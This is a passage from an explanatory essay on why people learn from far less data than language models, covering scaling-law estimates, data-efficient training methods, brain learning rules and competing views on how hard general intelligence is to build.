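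A finite increase in size saves less. If the number of parameters grows k-fold, the saving is [1 + (b/a)(1 − k⁻ᵃ)]^(1/b).

| Increase in parameters | Data saving, Besiroglu and colleagues' constants | Data saving, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 3.7 times |
| 20 times | 4.1 times | 4.5 times |
| 100 times | 5.3 times | 6.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 times | 7.3 times |
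| Unlimited | 7.1 times | 8.5 times |

A compute-optimal model that grew from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion would thus need about a quarter as much data. Patel makes the same argument, rounds the limit to about ten, and concludes that size can't explain a gap of thousands or more. He adds that different constants wouldn't change this conclusion.

In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) object that the scaling law treats size and data as independent, although increasing both together reduces the error by more than the law predicts. Their alternative raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power. This doesn't change the balance between the terms at the optimum, so the formula for the largest saving still holds. They fitted both versions of the law to two sets of models, and the resulting exponents give savings of about 3 to 14 times.

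### Where the scaling argument is weak

The derivation starts from a compute-optimal model, which is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers train a small model on far more data because a small model takes little compute to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ratio can reach 2,000 tokens per parameter.

For such a model the size term is much larger than the data term, so unlimited parameters would save much more data. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has 0.17 added to its error by its limited size and only 0.03 by its limited data. A model with unlimited parameters could reach the same error with about 170 times less data, or about 80 times less with the older constants. Some of the enormous training sets therefore reflect a choice to save money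 on running the model rather than how much data a network needs. Even a 170-fold saving would leave about 90 billion tokens, hundreds of times the number of words Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood.

The law is also uncertain for networks with a ratio of parameters to data close to the brain's. Hoffmann and colleagues' models had between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters, and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A brain with 100 trillion synapses that has taken in 200 million words has 500,000 synapses per word, whereas a compute-optimal model has one parameter for every 20 tokens. The formula fitted worst for five of the models with the fewest tokens per parameter, whose errors were unexpectedly high. Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't identify why, so they left these models out of their main fit. Ordinary training may therefore make even worse use of a huge network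 and little data than the formula predicts.

Finally, the models in the fit all learned by much the same method, mostly from text they saw only once. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice on dividing computation between size and data holds up well when the analysis changes, but this doesn't show that models trained another way would follow the same curve. The law describes the limits of size for today's usual method, which researchers can also change.

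### Using more computation on the same data

Until recently, developers had little reason to get more out of each document, because new text was easy to find. That is changing. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining computation grows fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by only 3 per cent.

The simplest method is to repeat the text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports from earlier work that, for ordinary language models, up to about four passes over the same data are nearly as good as the same amount of new data. Four passes therefore reduce the amount of distinct text needed by almost three-quarters. Further passes help less and less, and eventually the model starts to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting new text.

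Kim and colleagues looked for ways to delay this. They gave their models only 200 million tokens of web text, about the number of words in Patel's estimate for a person. As a baseline, they used the best model they could get by adjusting the number of passes and parameters in the usual way. They then made two changes:

1. *Shrink the weights more strongly.* Training programs often pull every weight slightly towards zero, which discourages memorising. The largest models needed a pull about 30 times as strong as usual. With it, larger models kept improving, whereas without it a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.
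2. *Train several models and average their predictions.* Each model in such an *ensemble* starts from different random weights and sees the text in a different order, so it picks up somewhat different patterns.

An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the baseline would have done with 3.75 times as much data. Kim and colleagues project that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would match the baseline with 5.17 times as much data. They also trained one small model on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage, so the finished system doesn't have to be large.

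They saved more data when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings averaged 39.2 per cent. The researchers put the data saving at 17.5 times, but part of this comes from better settings. Smaller training batches alone raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent, and might also have helped the model trained on 73 billion.

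| Method | Compared with | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|
| Up to four passes | New text throughout | Nearly 4 times |
| Stronger shrinking, one large model | Best usual training on 200 million tokens | 2.1 times measured, 2.3 projected |
| Stronger shrinking and an ensemble | Best usual training on 200 million tokens | 3.75 times measured, 5.2 projected |
| Repetition and an ensemble, mathematical text | Original settings on 73 billion tokens | 17.5 times |

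Changing the training task can also help a model learn more from limited text. A *diffusion language model* learns to restore randomly hidden tokens and writes by filling in a blank text over several steps. Its training is much like that of the masked models that do well in the BabyLM competition. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* that these models overtake ordinary ones when both train many times on a limited amount of text. One diffusion model overtook an ordinary model at programming after the equivalent of about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of code.

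*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of these models' advantage in learning from limited data to randomly masking tokens, so diffusion itself may contribute little. Ordinary language models did as well or better when trained with dropout and stronger weight decay.

A model can also use more computation on each token it reads. A *looped* model does this by passing the signal through the same layers several times. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports that small looped models needed so much less data than ordinary models to reach a given error that they also used less total training computation, at least when the ordinary models had been trained well past the compute-optimal point.

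### Making new training data

A model can write variations on its training text instead of training on the same text again. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) finds pairs of related documents in the training data, such as two reviews of one film, and trains a model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. The model then writes new documents based on the whole collection, which might include a third review of the film from a different angle. Another model trains on the originals and the new documents together.

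In models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, this method achieved up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have brought. No stronger model wrote the documents, so the gain didn't simply come from another model's training data, although a separate existing model helped find the related pairs.

Practice that improves a language model might not even need to involve language. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained models on grids of symbols that change step by step. In each sequence, a randomly generated rule sets each cell's next symbol based on the symbols around it, so the model has to work out the rule to predict the next grid. After 164 million tokens of grids, language modelling improved by up to 6 per cent, and models learned up to 1.6 times as fast. The grids helped more than 1.6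 billion tokens of extra ordinary text.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) found that this result depends on the network's starting weights, which weakens the evidence that a network can acquire a useful prior from abstract patterns alone. With the original starting weights, the study reproduced an improvement of 5.4 per cent from the grids. Making the random starting values for the tokens smaller improved the ordinary model by 9 per cent, and the grids then gave no further advantage.

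With only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, roughly the amount a child gets, extra training on grids or nested brackets still improved language modelling, even with good starting weights. By a billion tokens the benefit had disappeared. When every method had the same total computation, using some of it on artificial data never reduced the error on ordinary text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, more passes over the text worked better.

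Stern and colleagues also found that the models began to forget the artificial patterns as soon as they moved on to language. Mixing the patterns into the text throughout training prevented this, as replay does for other tasks, but didn't clearly improve the models' language.

None of these methods comes close to reducing the data needed by a factor of thousands. Multiplying 8.5 for unlimited size, 4 for repetition and 5.2 for ensembles gives about 180, which is too high because their gains partly overlap. But the gap between models and people is also smaller than a comparison of raw word counts implies, because the models' training text covers a breadth of knowledge that no person has.

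The brain may also use extra computation, for instance when the hippocampus replays experiences during sleep, but the brain has far less opportunity for this than a computer does. If people learn mainly by reworking their experience, they must need much less reworking than these networks do.

### Backpropagation and the brain

Backpropagation works backwards from the error in a network's answer. At each layer, it multiplies the error signal by the same weights that carried the original signal forward, which gives the exact effect of every weight on the final error.

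The brain probably can't run backpropagation. A synapse carries signals mainly in one direction, so the error would need separate return connections with strengths matching the forward ones, and nobody has found a mechanism that would keep them equal. A computer finishes the forward pass and stores the activity of every unit before it starts the backward pass, while brain cells are active all the time, and signals returning from later areas change earlier cells' activity instead of just carrying corrections.

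Researchers have therefore looked for learning rules that a brain could follow. In *feedback alignment*, error signals travel back through fixed random connections. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that small networks can learn this way, because the forward weights gradually adjust until the random signals become useful. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that feedback alignment and a related method did far worse than backpropagation at recognising ImageNet photographs. In 2019 Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet by letting the return connections learn too.

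Other proposals let the network's activity settle before any weights change. In *equilibrium propagation*, the network settles once by itself and again while its output is nudged towards the right answer. Each connection then changes according to how the activity of the two cells it joins differed between the two settled states. This rule uses only local information, but the settling makes each update slow on an ordinary computer. No published system at the level of the leading language models uses such a rule.

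This doesn't show that the brain has a better rule. The brain has to use local signals and slow, noisy cells, so it would need a different method even if backpropagation learned more from each example. Most of the proposed alternatives are also designed to approximate the corrections that backpropagation calculates exactly. If the brain does something similar, its rule is unlikely to explain why it needs so much less data.

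The brain's learning rule is unknown, and it may not be an approximation of backpropagation. In 2024 Yuhang Song and colleagues reported that a rule in which neural activity settles and the weights then change to preserve it can beat backpropagation when examples are few or arrive one at a time, or when tasks change. They used small networks, so it isn't clear how much of this would carry over to large ones.

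Better ways of using backpropagation's corrections have brought fairly modest gains. In tests that Moonshot AI published in 2025, Muon, a recent method for turning those corrections into weight changes, needed about half the computation of the previous standard method. That twofold gain is valuable to a company but small compared with the human advantage.

### Choosing examples

A learner that can choose its examples may need far fewer of them. Suppose objects lie on a scale from 0 to 1, with one type below some unknown point and another type above it. A learner that sees n random objects with their types can narrow the point down to a gap of 2/(n + 2) on average, so reaching a gap of 0.001 takes about 2,000 objects. A learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining gap halves it each time and needs only ten objects.

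People can take only partial advantage of this. In a 2008 study by Rui Castro and colleagues, people who chose their own examples in a task of this kind learned faster than those given random ones, but they improved less than a computer program that chose the best example every time. Choosing examples also helps less in most real tasks, because no single question rules out half the remaining possibilities.

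The benefit comes partly from making the choice and partly from getting better examples. In experiments by Douglas Markant and Todd Gureckis, people who chose which objects to learn about did better than others who saw the same objects in the same order. People choose objects that test their current guess, and those objects may be of little use to someone with a different guess.

In an older experiment, from 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein also gave two kittens nearly the same visual data. One kitten walked around a striped drum, and its movements carried the other around in a basket. Only the kitten that walked learned to guide its paws normally by sight, so acting on what it saw evidently mattered, not just the amount of visual data.

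Choosing examples also helps networks, but it often doesn't reduce the amount of data someone has to collect. In 2022 Sören Mindermann and colleagues trained a network to recognise clothes in a large, badly labelled set of web pictures. Their program selected the pictures the network would learn most from, and the network reached the usual accuracy in 18 times fewer training steps. But the program had to process many more pictures than it selected, whereas a child can turn towards an interesting sound without first hearing every other sound.

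This kind of choice differs from a curriculum that someone else sets in advance, which isn't adjusted to what the learner still gets wrong. Preset curricula did little to help models in the BabyLM competition.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

Feedback helps most when it corrects an error. In 2005, Harold Pashler and colleagues taught people foreign words and tested them again a week later. Showing the right answer after a mistake made people several times as likely to remember it, but showing it after a correct response made little difference.

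A system that only imitates experts misses this kind of correction. A program that copies a driver might make a mistake on one step in a thousand. If it has never seen how to recover, it stays lost after its first mistake, so on a 1,000-step drive it is lost for about 370 steps on average. If it can recover within a step, it is lost for about one.

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell tested a remedy in 2011 on a racing game. They let the program drive, had an expert give the right steering for the situations it reached, and retrained it with these corrections added to its training data. After 15 rounds it had stopped falling off the track. With ordinary imitation, recording more laps by the expert didn't help, because the laps were all alike.

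Pretraining a language model is also mostly imitation. Reinforcement learning lets the model learn from its own attempts, but the feedback often contains little information. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* estimates that a model learns roughly one bit from each task it attempts, because the only feedback is whether it succeeded. One bit is the most that a single yes-or-no result can provide. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average is about 0.011 bits per attempt, or about 11 bits for the thousand.

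When a teacher points out the wrong line in a proof, the student can correct it and often avoid the same mistake in other proofs, without having to fail hundreds more times to find out which line was wrong.

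## What the comparison implies for the difficulty of general intelligence

People learn to read, play table tennis and drive with brains whose genetic instructions fit into 750 megabytes, so it is possible for a compact learner to acquire many skills from modest amounts of data. Writers who agree that people learn from far less data than machines still disagree sharply about how hard it would be for engineers to find such a learner, and about whether AI needs one to do most of what people do.

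### Intelligence as learning or as performance

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He objected to judging a system by its skill at a fixed task, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. Leaving out some weights and averages, Chollet's measure for one task is

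skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is its average over a range of tasks. The difficulty of generalising is high when the test situations differ a lot from those the system trained on.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill level at the same new game. System A starts with 1 unit of relevant knowledge and gains 4 more from practice, while system B starts with 9 and gains 1. System B needed a quarter as much practice, but its score is half of A's because the formula divides by the total of starting and gained knowledge, which is 10 for B and 5 for A.

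Chollet's formula counts only information relevant to the task, so for any one game it would exclude most of a language model's training text. The exact amounts depend on the length of the shortest program that solves the task, which no general method can calculate. The formula is therefore more useful for designing tests than for scoring systems. Chollet designed the first ARC puzzles to fit it, and they require little more than basic knowledge of objects, numbers and shapes.

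Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a different definition in 2007. Their score adds up the reward an agent would earn in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Σ 2^(−K) × V

The measure weights V, the agent's expected reward in an environment, by 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. A slow learner loses reward while it is learning, but the measure does not penalize an agent for the knowledge it starts with, so a heavily pretrained model's score includes the full benefit of its pretraining.

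OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, regardless of how much data the systems needed. Chollet's definition includes efficient learning, but under OpenAI's, whether general intelligence requires it is an open question that depends on what the jobs involve and how much training costs.

*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also defines generality in terms of learning rather than knowledge. It compares two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, and Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual trips, but Beth can find her way anywhere and could even help plan another town's streets. According to the supplement, nobody has a mature theory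 of what makes some learning more like Beth's.

### A simple algorithm nobody has found

Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that intelligence has a fairly simple core and that language models lack it. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He views the whole cortex as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. With the same brain design, humans later invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had helped their ancestors survive on the savannah.

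*Cortical uniformity* is the idea that one procedure runs throughout the cortex. Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces it to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle and contrasts it with *evolved modularity*, the view that the brain's mechanisms evolved for separate purposes and that learning mostly adjusts them. If the cortex is uniform, the vision and language areas differ mainly in the signals they receive.

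Some experiments support this. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's laboratory reported on ferrets whose optic signals it had rerouted at birth into the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The auditory cortex developed cells tuned to the direction of lines, as visual cortex does, and the animals responded to the signals as light. However, the resulting maps were less orderly than those in normal visual cortex, so the two areas were not completely interchangeable. Cortical areas also differ in cell density and layer thickness. Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, defended the idea against Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning. He later added a warning that the essay contains mistakes, but he still thinks the cortex is largely uniform.

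A uniform cortex alone doesn't explain human intelligence, because a mouse's cortex has much the same layered structure. Byrnes points out that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, which is easy to explain if a simple algorithm improves greatly with size. But a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and people can learn from previous generations through language. Size and culture might explain much of what Byrnes attributes to the algorithm.

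Byrnes's most unusual claim is that something like one consumer gaming graphics card could train an AGI from scratch and run it at human speed. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information when fully compressed. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. The psychologist Thomas Landauer's 1986 estimate was lower, about a billion bits over a lifetime. He based it on how quickly people take in and forget material such as text and pictures, so it leaves out much of what people know about moving and seeing.

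Computation is a harder constraint than memory. Byrnes expects training to take a thousand times less computation than language models used in 2022. Training PaLM, one of the largest that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second could do a thousandth of that in about 290 days. But a machine that learns at human speed, running day and night, would need 12 years to get through 18 years of 16-hour days. To finish in 290 days, it would have to learn 15 times faster than a person or need much less experience. Even if Byrnes's estimate is a thousand times too low, training would take about as much computation as PaLM's did, far less than today's largest models take.

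Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist without anyone having found it, even though it would make a lot of money. He points out that some simple inventions, such as wheels on suitcases, came surprisingly late, and that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, despite a million-dollar prize, although the proof may turn out to be elegant.

This is a good reply to the objection, but it also weakens Byrnes's case that the discovery is near. A short description can be very hard to find. A 128-bit password takes up 16 bytes, and nobody could find it by trying every possibility. The small genome shows that the instructions for building a learner can be compact, but it doesn't limit how long finding them might take. Byrnes himself guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

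### Several unsolved problems

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Byrnes that current methods lack something fundamental, but concludes that AGI is far away. In late 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than 0.1 per cent. Bouchard lists six unsolved research problems: planning in nested steps, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability.

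This argument is strongest for skills that lack training data. Privacy keeps recordings of psychotherapy sessions so scarce that even teachers of psychotherapy have trouble showing them to students. Negotiations between companies or governments mostly take place in private. If a system needs thousands of times as many examples as a person does to learn such work, nobody can supply them, however much a company spends.

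Changing conditions make the shortage worse. Bouchard's example is AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, whose weights did not change after training. It beat professionals in short matches, but some top players suspect that its results stopped improving because the few hundred players at its level met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. Bouchard expects AlphaStar to beat a human opponent over five games in one sitting but lose over 100 games spread across a month.

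Bouchard calculates that people learn StarCraft over 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar did. The calculation deliberately exaggerates human practice by assuming that a 35-year-old professional has played for 16 hours a day since birth, equivalent to about 23 years of nonstop play. For AlphaStar, Bouchard uses the disputed figure of 60,000 years. With the lower estimate of 13,300 years, the ratio falls to about 570. Either ratio supports Bouchard's point about adapting to new opponents, but both are based on a 2019 program and are little help in judging how fast the gap is closing.

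Bouchard also cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that another scale-up of the same size in reinforcement learning for language models would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This is a strong objection to relying only on more of the same training, though a method that learned more from each attempt would weaken it.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenges the step from "AI needs a new approach" to "AGI is far off". It uses *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If *a* years have passed since the last comparable advance, the chance of another within *t* years is

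t / (a + t)

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared nine years before the essay. That gives a 25 per cent chance (3/12) of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 per cent chance within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent after about five years.

The rule does not account for how hard the remaining problems are, and the answer depends heavily on how many advances AGI needs. By the end of 2032, 6.6 years after the essay, the chance of one advance on the scale of the transformer is 42 per cent. If each of Bouchard's six problems needed its own advance of that size, and they were independent, the chance of all six would be about 0.6 per cent, which is still above Bouchard's limit of 0.1 per cent. The problems are also probably not independent, since a method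 that generalised much better would need less data too. Bouchard's confidence is hard to justify unless advances come much more slowly than the rule implies.

### Known parts, at a higher price

The LessWrong essay on sample efficiency disputes the premise that Byrnes and Bouchard share. It attributes most of the gap to people's prior knowledge, which networks trained from scratch lack, and to the brain's much larger size. According to the essay, known techniques (world models, replay, synthetic data and better continual learning) would close most of the remaining gap. Most of these techniques use more computation for each real example, so training an AGI would probably take at least a thousand times more computation than the best gaming card could provide.

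The experiments on games are the strongest support for this, since people slowed down without familiar cues, and built-in assumptions let EMPA learn roughly as efficiently as people. But EMPA's designers wrote those assumptions by hand for a narrow family of games. The essay's argument depends on a network being able to acquire equally useful assumptions about the whole world, and the evidence for that is weaker.

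One of its two main examples of an easy gain, practice on grids of changing symbols, is also less convincing now, because Stern and colleagues found that better starting weights could remove the advantage. Even combined, the methods with measured savings would reduce the data needed by much less than a thousandfold.

The essay concedes that researchers still have to work out how to combine the parts in open-ended settings. One commenter compares this to the situation 20 years before the transformer was invented, when the ingredients existed but nobody had a clear idea of how to build one from them. On that view, "a few missing parts" and "a missing breakthrough" may describe the same situation. Byrnes grants that the brain could in principle resemble an enormous language model, but rejects the idea because brains keep learning, plan with an internal model and have circuits that look nothing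 like a transformer's.

### A better way to generalise

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever both expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because companies train them on every problem they can find and then generate more.

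This could explain a common frustration with programming models. A model fixes one bug and introduces another, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. Sutskever suspects that developers unintentionally choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on, so test scores rise faster than the model's usefulness.

Sutskever also argues that people may see and move well because hundreds of millions of years of evolution prepared them for it, but that nothing similar could have prepared them for mathematics or programming. If people also learn those reliably, he reasons, they must simply have a better way of learning. Part of it may be a good *value function*, an internal estimate of how well things are going, like the critic that helped to train Sony's table tennis robot. A learner driver, for example, can tell almost at once that the car is drifting,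 without waiting for an examiner to say so. Sutskever has ideas about the underlying principle but would not discuss them, so nobody else can assess them. He also allows that nerve cells may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the human method harder to copy.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel similarly argues that people are on a different scaling curve from today's models. He doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and attributes most of the progress to wider and better data. As evidence, he cites a report that open models lag only four months behind the best closed ones. A competitor can collect a model's answers and train on them, but can't copy unpublished training methods that way. The short lag fits his explanation, but it could also occur if researchers at different companies discover the same methods at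 about the same time.

### Does one ability underlie reading and driving?

People learn to read and drive, though evolution did not select them for either. Many writers infer that a single general ability must underlie both skills. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes this argument by comparing people with animals. People have no instinct for diving through the air like a falcon or through the sea like a sperm whale, but they have built machines that go faster than a falcon and deeper than a sperm whale.

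The argument rules out a separate inborn module for every skill, but a collection of old abilities that people can combine in new ways would explain the same facts as a single general ability. Reading and driving, for example, both depend on sight, memory, attention and practised movements, all of which are much older than books and cars. Dyslexia is some evidence for a collection, since people with it have lasting trouble learning to read but may learn other things easily.

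Cultures have also shaped these skills to fit the people who learn them. In 2006 Mark Changizi and colleagues found that the ways strokes meet in letters and other symbols tend to match the ways edges meet in natural scenes, which the visual system already handles well. Over centuries, writing systems could change much more than brains could. Car designers also settled on controls that drivers find easier than those of Ford's Model T, which had its throttle on the steering column and a middle pedal for reverse. Road builders add lane markings and warning signs, and governments set speed limits.

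In a 2008 experiment, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith taught one person an invented language for describing moving coloured shapes, then taught the next person whatever the first had produced, and so on along a chain of ten people. The language became more regular and easier to learn, although nobody was trying to improve it. Someone who saw only the final version might overestimate how good people are at learning languages.

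The skills that people commonly learn are a biased sample, because cultures tend to drop or redesign the ones that hardly anyone can master. Barcodes hold numbers just as print does, but they are made for scanners, and people can decode them only slowly. People also struggle to multiply long numbers in their heads, and they can't match the best chess programs. When Dubey and colleagues removed the cues that game designers normally provide, people took 11 times as long to finish a simple game.

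Human skill at mathematics is harder to explain away, because nobody can redesign mathematical facts to suit learners, although teachers and notation can make them easier to grasp. But people vary in how well they learn it. At an hour a day for 190 days a year, students spend about 2,300 hours on mathematics over 12 years of school, and many still leave without being comfortable with algebra. Sutskever's argument is strongest for people who learn mathematics or programming well, who may not be typical.

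The bias reduces the human advantage but does not remove it. People eventually learned to play the redesigned games, and they can do a very wide range of things. Sutskever says a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by continuing to learn.

### What evolution's success shows

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, ought to be able to produce it too. This argument seems to show that general intelligence is possible and fairly easy to find.

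Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), point out a flaw in treating human evolution as evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Everyone who considers the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens. Suppose there are a trillion suitable planets. If intelligence evolves on half of them, there are 500 billion civilisations, and if it evolves on one in a billion, there are 1,000. In both cases, every civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its planet, so its members couldn't use that fact to tell which case they were in. This is an *observation selection effect*.

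Whether the argument holds depends partly on an unresolved dispute about probability. Some philosophers think that people should favour theories under which more observers exist. In the example, this rule would multiply the odds that intelligence is easy by 500 million, while without it the odds would not change. But the rule would also make anyone almost certain that the universe is enormous, just because a larger universe holds more observers, and many find that hard to accept.

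Shulman and Bostrom also consider *convergent evolution*, in which similar abilities evolve separately. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was probably a simple worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. Yet octopuses can learn to open jars, and some crows make tools. Human observers could exist without clever octopuses, so the selection effect doesn't explain octopus intelligence as easily. This suggests that moderate intelligence is not very hard to reach from a simple nervous system. The step from there to human intelligence may still be hard, since it seems to have happened only once. The common ancestor's nervous system may also have been unusually easy to build on.

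Engineers can't simply repeat evolution. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, Shulman and Bostrom estimate that matching the computation in the whole evolution of intelligence would take more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law, under which computing power doubles about every two years. Engineers can take shortcuts, such as studying the brain directly or starting from what people have written. But the evolutionary argument was supposed to establish how much these shortcuts save, so it can't assume the answer.

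People exist and learn quickly, so a data-efficient learner is possible, however unlikely people were to arise. The selection effect limits only how much we can infer from their existence about the length of the search.

### Paying once for training

AI companies are betting that they don't need human-like sample efficiency, because one trained model serves many users. As an invented example, suppose it costs $100 million to teach a model a professional skill and $50,000 to teach a person. Ignoring the cost of running the model, training it is cheaper if it replaces the training of more than 2,000 people. That training costs $100 per worker in an occupation with a million workers, but $200,000 per worker in a specialism with 500, where the company may also have to pay much of the $100 million again whenever the work changes.

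The same argument applies to a gap of any size, as long as enough people need the skill and enough data exists. The LessWrong essay argues that even a permanent hundredfold disadvantage would not prevent rapid automation. Patel broadly agrees about common tasks, but in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* he doubts that practice on millions of checkable tasks would prepare a model to win a court case or build a business. He also expects more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026, because they often face new kinds of problems and AI makes their work more valuable.

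In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan agree that the key evidence for testing the bet would be transfer from tasks with plentiful data, such as games and programming, to tasks where data is scarce. Narayanan expects AI to learn many jobs only inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can improve, partly because mistakes there are expensive. He would count strong transfer from games to open-ended work as evidence against his view. Cotra worries that companies will use simulations and their own internal work to build a system that learns new tasks from very few examples, and that outsiders will have little warning.

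Byrnes's favourite test would also be hard to apply. He says existing AI can't found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Narayanan objects that success in business depends on an advantage over competitors, who could use the same AI. A system might therefore fail the test even if it were better than any human founder.

### Progress, jobs and limits on computing power

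The table compares what the views imply. Some entries are inferences, since not everyone has written about every subject.

| View | Speed of progress | Limits on large data centres | Jobs where data is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: one simple algorithm is missing | Sudden once somebody finds it | Of little use | Open to AI soon after the discovery |
| Bouchard: several basic problems are unsolved | Slow, with AGI very unlikely before 2033 | Not urgent as protection against AGI | Safe for a long time |
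| LessWrong essay: known parts need combining | Fast but uneven | Useful, especially for training | Automated later than others |
| Patel and Sutskever: people generalise by an unknown principle | Limited by data until somebody finds the principle | Would slow large systems more than research | Mostly human until then |
| AI companies: inefficient training is affordable | Fast while spending grows | Useful | Open to AI if skills transfer well |

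The results of 2026 don't fit neatly into any one row. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores between March and September is evidence against Bouchard's claim that generalisation has barely improved, and in favour of the companies' bet. The rise is weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much relevant practice went into training GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer.

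On tasks that resemble a job, however, agents tested on Continual Learning Bench gained fairly little from experience. This supports Patel and Bouchard, though newer models may do better. But Zhu and colleagues' robots needed very little replay to keep their old skills. There has therefore been some progress on continual learning, contrary to what Bouchard's list implies, but more in keeping skills than in acquiring them from little data.

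No published system resembles the one Byrnes expects. This is only weak evidence against him, because he predicts that the new approach will look unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes people. He thinks getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. If so, neither steady progress in today's models nor a lack of it would give much warning of superintelligence.

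The disagreement matters most for governments that want to control AI by limiting large data centres. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could train the new kind of system, and that the crucial research consists of small experiments that anyone can publish. Sutskever's history of the field partly supports him. AlexNet, the network that began the deep learning boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. But the transformer became important only after companies tested it at much larger scales. A limit on computing power could therefore barely slow the discovery of a better learning method but still delay its use, unless the method needed as little hardware as Byrnes thinks.
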